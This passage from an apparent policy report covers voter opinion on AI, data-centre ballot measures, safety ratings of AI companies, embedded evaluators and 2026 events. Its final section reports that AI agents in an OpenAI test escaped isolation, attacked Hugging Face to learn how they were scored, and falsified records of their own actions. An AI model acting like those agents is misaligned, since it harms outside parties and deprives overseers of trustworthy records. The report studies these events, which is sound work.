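| Boudreau | September 2026 | Priorities for the president and Congress, with several answers allowed | 16% |
| Mills | After the November 2026 election | What drove their vote | 1% |

These numbers do not show AI rising and then collapsing as an issue. Navigator's own figure, which is comparable over time, more than doubled from 7% the previous December, but 60% of its respondents named inflation and the cost of living. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities.

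The 1% figure needs the most caution, because Buchanan gave it during a webinar and Mills reports neither the sample size nor the exact wording. Buchanan added that poll respondents, when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This looks like the latent opinion that Culpepper and Lee describe, where people want something done but are not voting on it.

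Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Although workers notice when a colleague loses a job, they would not notice a model's reasoning becoming harder to monitor.

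### The votes on data centres

On the day of the November midterm elections, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services. Opponents of development won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that favoured development. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments.

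The 40 wins are not independent pieces of evidence. Trapnell (2026) notes in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, including four on rezoning in one town, Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. Towns also tend to vote on data centres when a developer wants to build one and some residents object, so the results don't show how an average town would vote.

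However, opinion polls do point the same way. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near them, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In Navigator's polls, opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% in December to 58% in September.

Voters could rank AI last among their reasons for voting and still vote against it in nearly every local ballot measure, because the result doesn't depend on how much they care about the issue. The people who get a question about a data centre onto the ballot have to care a great deal, but someone who goes to the polls because of grocery prices will find the question there and answer it too.

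Visibility is another explanation. Residents can see a data centre and hear its cooling fans, but they can't see that a model's weights are badly guarded. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

But cost may matter more than visibility, because higher electricity bills can affect people who never see a data centre. Trapnell lists voters' worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also points to electricity costs and local control. In Navigator's poll, the most common concern about data centres was that they would use too much energy and raise bills (44%), followed by their use of scarce water (38%).

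Local effects cannot explain all of the opposition to data centres. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, though more opposed building them in their own community. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thinks wider anxieties about AI affect how people see data centres, but he warned against dismissing their practical objections as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing".

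A survey experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could describe the same data centre to all respondents, with the same noise and effect on bills, but tell half of them that it is for AI and the other half that it is for storing family photographs. Any extra opposition in the first group would come from feelings about AI.

The ballots fail the aim test because a data-centre ban in Sunbury, Ohio, gives a developer no reason to guard its model weights better, whatever the voters' motive. If people mainly object to the cost, a company can satisfy them by paying for its own power supply. If their opposition to data centres reflects wider worries, the company can do the same without addressing those worries.

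They do suggest that a policy can win even when few voters consider the issue a priority, if someone puts the question to them directly. This happened with California's 2020 privacy vote. A statewide measure requiring outside inspections of AI developers might pass in the same way, but someone would first have to draft it, pay for the campaign and withstand the companies' opposition.

### What a scandal does to opinion

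An experiment can test whether press coverage changes people's minds about a technical subject by choosing at random who reads what. Polls cannot show this, because people who read the coverage may differ from those who don't. Culpepper, Jung and Lee ran such an experiment on coverage of bank scandals in *Banklash*. Early in 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In every country, at least 40% said they understood the important issues in finance only slightly well or not well at all.

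About 17,500 of these people took part in the first experiment. Each read one of eight articles modelled on real news reports. Five covered a scandal at a bank in the reader's own country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of American customers. One of these gave only the basic story. The other four each added either the views of a left-wing party, the views of a right-wing party, an account of bankers' close ties to government, or the experience of a victim. The control group read ordinary business news about a retailer, such as Office Depot.

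Participants then rated six statements about regulation, for example that bank executives should face jail if they take excessive risks that endanger jobs and the economy. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more support for stricter rules.

All five scandal articles raised support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. That is 13% to 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores differ. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The differences between the articles were too small to distinguish from chance, so naming a victim or a political party did not clearly increase the effect.

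Later that year, the researchers ran a third survey of about 17,800 people, testing an article about a different bank scandal in each country. The average effect was 0.06, roughly half as large as before. The effect was clear in Australia and France both times, in Germany and the United States only the first time, and in Britain only the second. It was not clear in Switzerland either time, perhaps because the Swiss trust their banks more. The average across countries is better evidence than any one country's result.

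*Banklash* does not show whether the effects lasted. People gave their opinions right after reading, and the later survey used new scandals, so it did not measure what remained of the first effect. The researchers surveyed the same people more than once, partly to study persistence in other work, but the paper does not report those results.

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a later experiment that is closer to AI, with 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy gained access to private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. They supported stricter regulation of technology companies more than people who read about a retailer did. The effect ranged from 0.10 points in the United Kingdom to 0.32 in the United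 States, again on a five-point scale, and people on the left and right reacted similarly.

The article also raised the issue's personal importance to readers by 0.44 points. This is encouraging because the 2026 polls found low salience for AI. But readers rated the importance of technology regulation on its own, not relative to health care or the cost of living. A person could move from 3 to 4 on that scale and still leave technology off a list of their top two issues.

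Reading about the scandal made people much angrier, by about 1.6 points, and the researchers conclude that this anger produced nearly all of the change in opinion. That conclusion is less certain than the article's overall effect on opinion, because the researchers could randomly assign who read the article but not who became angry. The article also mentioned that Facebook's parent company had escaped legal liability, which may have angered readers separately from the data breach. As in the bank experiments, people answered soon after reading.

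These experiments are good evidence that scandal coverage can change opinion on a subject most people find difficult, but weaker evidence that it would help with a particular hidden AI risk. Both used stories about a company that had done something wrong, and a gradual decline in developers' ability to monitor their models may not be any company's fault. Both also measured support for regulation across several topics. An article about poorly guarded model weights might increase support for regulating AI in general, and legislators could respond with a law on chatbots and children instead.

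### How researchers price a feature nobody sells

Sales figures do not show what customers would pay for a safety measure that no company offers, so researchers can use choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical products. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Each user made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could also choose neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

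Zou then estimated how strongly each feature affected the choices. The method, called a conditional logit, gives each plan a score, V, which falls with its price and with each unwelcome feature. The probability of choosing plan A over plan B is

e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Suppose each extra dollar in monthly price lowers a plan's score by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.448. These coefficients are invented, but their ratio gives Zou's actual estimate of the value of avoiding human review, $11.20 a month (0.448 ÷ 0.04). If two plans cost the same and differ only in human review, about 61% of people choose the one without it. If that plan costs $11.20 a month more, the two scores are equal and people split evenly.

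Participants valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. They focused more on privacy when the task was sensitive. For highly sensitive tasks, the value they placed on avoiding human review rose to $15.24, and the value of keeping conversations out of training rose to $4.35.

People may dislike human review more because a stranger reading their messages is easier to picture than a model learning from them. They may also be right that it is worse for them. Companies sometimes need people to read conversations to investigate misuse, so promising no human review, the feature customers value most, could make this safety work harder.

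No one in the experiment had to pay, and its estimates leave out choices of "neither", so they describe only people who would buy one of the plans. People seem less willing to pay in practice. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more privacy tools, and this knowledge predicted tool use better than a one-point difference in concern did. Zou concludes that lack of information holds people back more than lack of interest, although people who care about privacy may also be more likely to look up the policy.

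Zou found that 41% of people who knew of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may build trust, or people who trust it may be more likely to use it. But customers can't learn from months of good answers who can copy the model's weights, so trust that comes from use is a poor guide to how safe a model is from risks they can't see.

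### A label that guarantees no leak

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 participants made choices for small amounts of real money, with 50 coins worth a dollar. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system choose a personalised one worth 35. In most groups, using the AI meant sharing data that might leak to a seller, who would then raise a later price by 30 coins. In the comparison groups, a random lottery imposed the same surcharge without a data leak.

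Participants then bid for a label that would remove this danger in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Because bids didn't affect the price, the best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them. A lower bid risked missing a label worth buying, and a higher bid risked paying too much.

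The label's monetary value was at most 15 coins, because a participant could always take the standard basket and give up the 15-coin difference. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 for people who had not used it. Some participants knew that the chance of a surcharge was 30%, which made its expected cost 9 coins, but the AI users among them still bid an average of 17.3.

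Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign of strong demand for trustworthy labels, but there are two reasons to be less confident. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so confused people bidding at random would also have averaged about 15. People also bid about as much to avoid the lottery as to avoid a leak, which suggests that they were paying for certainty more than for privacy.

Privacy did matter once a leak had happened. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three or four coins, while those who had lost the lottery did not. Vague risks also made people sharing demographic data avoid the AI more. When participants knew the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half used the AI in every group. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 34% of those sharing demographic data used the AI, compared with 56% of those facing the lottery. Most hidden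 AI risks have no agreed probability, so uncertainty might make customers more cautious if they have been told about the risk.

The label was also perfect, and participants had no reason to doubt it, so Erlei and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on what real labels could achieve. An auditor, for example, could not honestly guarantee that nobody will ever steal a model's weights.

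### Putting a price on a developer's safety

Neither experiment included a developer's safety practices, such as weight security or a binding promise to pause. The results may not apply to these practices, because privacy mostly benefits the customer who pays for it, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. One customer's $5 a month would also barely change the chance of a theft, so even a customer who cares a great deal could reasonably leave others to pay. Some people do pay for benefits they share with everyone, as buyers of dolphin-safe tuna did, so it is unclear how much customers would pay for these practices.

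Zou's method could help to answer it. One of the imaginary plans could come from a developer whose protection of its model weights had passed an outside inspection, and half the participants could first read a short explanation of what might happen if the weights were stolen. If only those participants paid more for the inspected developer's plan, ignorance would be the main obstacle. If neither group did, better information alone would probably not create commercial pressure. The customers who flocked to Anthropic in the week it weakened its safety policy might then have done so even if they had read the policy.

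## Ratings and audits of AI companies

A customer willing to pay more for a careful developer would need to know which developers are careful. Several groups now rate AI companies, partly to provide that information and partly to embarrass the companies that lag behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" as one of its aims. Ratings can help show whether companies do worse on the safety matters outsiders cannot see. Ratings with several editions also give some idea of whether being rated changes what companies do.

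### Promises to the White House

The commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 allow a fairly direct comparison of the companies, because every signatory promised nearly the same eight things. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion.

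The second column of figures below averages the published scores of six leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% |
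| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Model weight security | 17% | 44% |

Weight security came last in both columns. The 17% average is unfair to several signatories that largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard. The average would also rise to 23% if Palantir received full marks, as the results table shows, but the text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero.

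All six leading developers have model weights valuable enough to steal, although Meta was publicly releasing those of its main models at the time. The other five average 53% on weight security, slightly above their 47% for work on society's greatest challenges, which covers highly visible causes: cancer detection, climate change and education. The scores therefore only partly support the idea that companies neglect what nobody sees.

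The score for the top commitment is also inflated, because half of the companies made no images or audio and passed automatically. The other half still averaged 84%.

In their public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, while publishing a safety evaluation may make it harder to sell.

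### Grades from a panel of experts

The latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six categories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, tests of models and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the categories that matched their expertise, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each category, then averaged the categories to get an overall grade. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

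| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | 0.4 |

The last column shows each letter grade as a number, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The numbers are slightly low because the institute rounds grades down.

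Companies did best at sharing information, which is visible by definition, and worst at existential safety. Existential safety covers plans for controlling systems that could exceed human abilities, monitoring of models that companies use internally, and related research. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies.

A D+ in existential safety is not directly comparable to a B+ in information sharing, because existential safety is a much harder problem. A company can publish its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a chatbot, in an afternoon. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system more capable than its makers, so a company could work hard on the problem and still deserve a D. Low grades in existential safety are better evidence that the problem is unsolved than that companies ignore it because it is hard to see.

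Risk assessment is another mostly hidden category, since customers don't see a developer testing whether its model could help with a cyberattack. Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher on it than on current harms. Still, no company had tested the graded model in a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none had its evaluations reviewed by anyone truly independent. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used its model broadly for a period before outsiders finished testing it.

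Companies with good grades in the visible categories also tended to have good grades in the hidden ones. Richer developers can afford more of both kinds of work, so this pattern could appear even if visible work crowds out hidden work within each company, as in the multitask model.

### Whether scores rose after the ratings began

The first of the index's four editions appeared in 2024. *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies received a D+ or lower. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades have improved since then, although the indicators have changed.

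The later editions give more detailed scores. Seven companies appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025), and July 2026 edition. Their average score rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. Of the eight companies graded in December, only Meta scored higher the following July.

The letter grades exaggerate some of these changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI rose from a D to a D+, Google DeepMind stayed at a D, and every other company stayed at an F. On risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+. They may have tested less carefully, or the reviewers may have expected more of them as their models became more powerful.

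Meta rose in the index after it published a fuller safety framework and began to engage with risks from advanced AI. This looks like the kind of response the institute wants, but the index may have had little to do with these changes, because Meta had also reshuffled its leadership and new legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the questionnaire.

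A researcher would need to compare rated companies with similar unrated ones to isolate the effect of the ratings. The institute chooses companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard of models, so a researcher could in principle compare companies just above and just below the cutoff, much as Johnson did with workplace-safety press releases. But the index covers only nine companies, which is far too few for this comparison to show anything.

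Ratings do attract news coverage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July grades. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. But the institute was already grading all four companies when they did so, so the prospect of a worse grade evidently did not stop them.

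### Openness rose once and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a longer record of how companies respond to raters. It measures what a developer discloses, not whether its models are safe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, grouped into the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

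| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that rating AI companies can change their behavior. The researchers had stopped relying on public documents and asked each company for a report. On average, the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures to prepare these reports.

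The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little. Every company in the 2024 edition had submitted a report, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. Scores also fell for companies that were in both editions, with OpenAI losing 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

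Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. They disclosed more about their safety tests, but often didn't describe the methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

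Wan and colleagues think these large differences show that openness depends more on each company's own priorities than on any industry-wide pressure. They make a partial exception for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all finished in the middle of the ranking. These famous companies seem to want to avoid a very low score but have no reason to seek a high one. If so, reputational pressure sets a minimum standard but does little to raise openness above it.

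IBM, which scored 95, sells mainly to other businesses, as do AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that these four earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. Their customers may explain the difference, since business buyers have lawyers who ask where the training data came from. It could also be that a company that is not racing to build the most capable model has fewer secrets to protect.

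### What companies choose to study

AI companies publish a lot of research on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, so they don't do only the safety work that customers can see. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help identify the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

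Harm to people using the models got much less attention. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. After dividing credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted six company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None examined addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although families were already suing Character.ai over such cases.

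This counts against the simple claim that companies neglect technical problems because the public cannot see them. Strauss and colleagues give a mainly commercial explanation. Alignment makes a model more useful, and early work on it helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products famous. A study showing that a chatbot misleads patients or is addictive for teenagers could drive away customers and give evidence to people suing its maker. They also point to the influence of researchers worried about existential risk, who see the model itself as the source of danger.

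On this account, public anger gives a company more reason to fix a visible harm but less reason to publish research on it. Counting papers would miss a company that fixed a harm without publishing. It would also miss most work on securing model weights, which few companies would describe in a journal.

The commercial explanation is weaker because universities, which have no product to protect, did little better. Only 6% of their papers covered the same areas. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics lack data on how people use deployed models, because companies do not share it. Researchers everywhere may also have found alignment more interesting. The 4% figure comes from a search for particular words in titles and abstracts, and the papers all predate August 2025, when the suicides of young chatbot users became major news.

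### What a score leaves out

The White House study rates companies on three weight-security indicators, which cover secure storage, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on staff access. A company that did all three but disclosed none of them would score 0%, while a company that did only the first and published a page about it would score 33%. A customer who trusted the rating would choose the less secure company.

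A company that does not disclose its security measures may have a good reason, because a detailed account of them would help a thief. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* acknowledges this but notes that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each indicator. A company can therefore say that it has an insider-threat programme, as Anthropic did, without explaining how to evade it, although readers still cannot verify that the programme works.

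Raters who count non-disclosure as failure give companies a reason to disclose, but also a reason to polish their written policies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. None of the 37 indicators in its index therefore measures weight security in practice. The reviewers could credit only plans, and they praised Google DeepMind for tying its safeguards to security levels devised by RAND, a research organisation. A developer whose weights were stolen could keep the theft secret and retain the same score.

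The choice of indicators also reflects the rater's opinions. Companies get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A careful company might oppose that call. The institute lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators within a category, and it weights all six categories equally in the overall grade. If existential safety counted for half of the overall grade, Anthropic would get a C instead of a C+, and Meta's D+ would become a D or D−, but the top four companies would stay in the same order.

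Raters can test products themselves instead of relying on what companies disclose. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a safety index based on how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one, in which testers try common tricks for getting around a refusal. A company can't raise its score by publishing a policy. But outsiders can test only what they can access, and a model with excellent refusals may run on a poorly secured server. A customer who sees one number labelled "safety" could easily miss that it doesn't cover server security.

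### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

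OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

A METR report from 5 November is an example of what such access can produce. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Customers might have noticed that the models were better, but they could not have known the cause, which matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI. METR also said Anthropic's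 August risk report had understated the acceleration.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it, although METR does not sell AI models itself. Five days later, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the timing does not show that METR's report forced the admission.

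Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both have inside access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings. But bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, so METR is better placed to create public pressure.

METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no legal right of entry, unlike the workplace inspectors whose press releases made nearby employers safer. No one has published an equivalent of its estimate for Google DeepMind or xAI, so nobody can say which company's research is accelerating fastest. There is also no rule for deciding when a finding is bad enough to announce.

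Voluntary access also directs bad publicity at the companies that accept scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR access, and METR found that the company's risk report had understated a danger. A rival that admits no evaluators avoids such a finding, however serious its own risks are. If customers or investors punished Anthropic for the finding, other companies would have a reason to keep evaluators out.

The new arrangements suit some hidden risks better than others. METR and Apollo Research can check whether developers are losing the ability to monitor their models, and repeated estimates of how fast AI is accelerating research could become an indicator that reporters follow. Testing the security of model weights requires people who break into computer systems for a living, and none of the four groups mainly does that work. Weight security may therefore stay unmeasured even at the companies that have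 let evaluators in, although it is the hidden risk an inspector could check most easily.

Governments could require AI companies to give auditors access. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. If every leading developer had to admit an auditor, none could avoid criticism by refusing access. What the public learned would still depend on what the auditors were allowed to publish.

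## AI companies under public attention, July to December 2026

Few people read safety ratings or audit reports, but in the second half of 2026 hidden AI risks became general news. AI agents attacked another company during a test, a researcher's warning about extinction reached a huge audience, and two leading developers held back models. We have no comparison case, so we can't tell what the companies would have done without public attention, but the order of events makes some explanations more likely than others.

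### A test that turned into a break-in

In the second week of July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many had mistakenly been given an impossible task and had started looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

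The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified steps, all on a small scale. Developers rely on these records to monitor their models, so this may be the more worrying finding, but it is much harder to picture than a break-in.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that they disclosed any important removals. They also say that, while drafting, they considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's invitation have some reason to soften their criticism.

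OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which names Modal Labs as a second victim. The Decoder reported soon afterwards that Anthropic's agents had also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Of these incidents, the one that became famous was OpenAI's, which had victims outside the company.

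### From a staff letter to a viral post

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, but did not ask for a pause. OpenAI backed the proposal in a company statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

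On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for some months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gizmodo notes that he had first given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had more than 150 million views two days after it went up, and complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about it.

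One response that month was a call to boycott all generative AI. It is unclear how many people took part or whether any company lost noticeable revenue.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or group statements since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it, but that can't explain a gap this large.

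One difference was that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes this as the moment the warning became explosive. A senior researcher who is staying is harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a single departing employee.

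Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, few people were angry with AI companies. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. But opinion had turned in February and March, just as Sharma resigned, and his post reached few people compared with Coxon's. The backlash may have helped Coxon's post spread, but it was evidently not enough on its own.

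The break-in and the employees' letter also came between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. By September, reporters could connect a warning about losing control of AI to an event that had already happened. This would fit Birkland's theory of focusing events, except that the event seems to have alarmed specialists seven weeks before the general public.

Anthropic's planned share sale gave the press another reason to cover the story. Axios reported that the sale could value the company at $2 trillion, and that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". Both interpretations made the story more interesting to people who didn't follow AI research.

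Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A small accident, such as who shares a post first, can start a cascade. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

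If luck plays a large part, public pressure will often arrive at the wrong time. The most detailed evidence about how the agents behaved came out in July and August. Coxon's post, which gave an insider's opinion but no new measurements, drew far more attention.

### Did the attention last?

To tell whether attention faded, researchers would need the same measure before, during and after September. Each existing measure covers only part of that period.

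The longest series comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to about 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reports. The alarm that followed ChatGPT's release had eased, much as Downs would have predicted.

Concern about AI ending humanity later returned, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures for the share who were concerned.

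| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

These figures don't show how much of the change came after Coxon's post, since it could have happened at any time over three years. But the split matters because, in Culpepper and Lee's theory, what a scandal can do depends on a shared gut reaction. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried. By 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politicians seemed less divided. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

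At the end of September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In October, a third told ABC News that the risk of extinction was high. The two figures measure different things, because someone can be concerned about a risk without considering it high.

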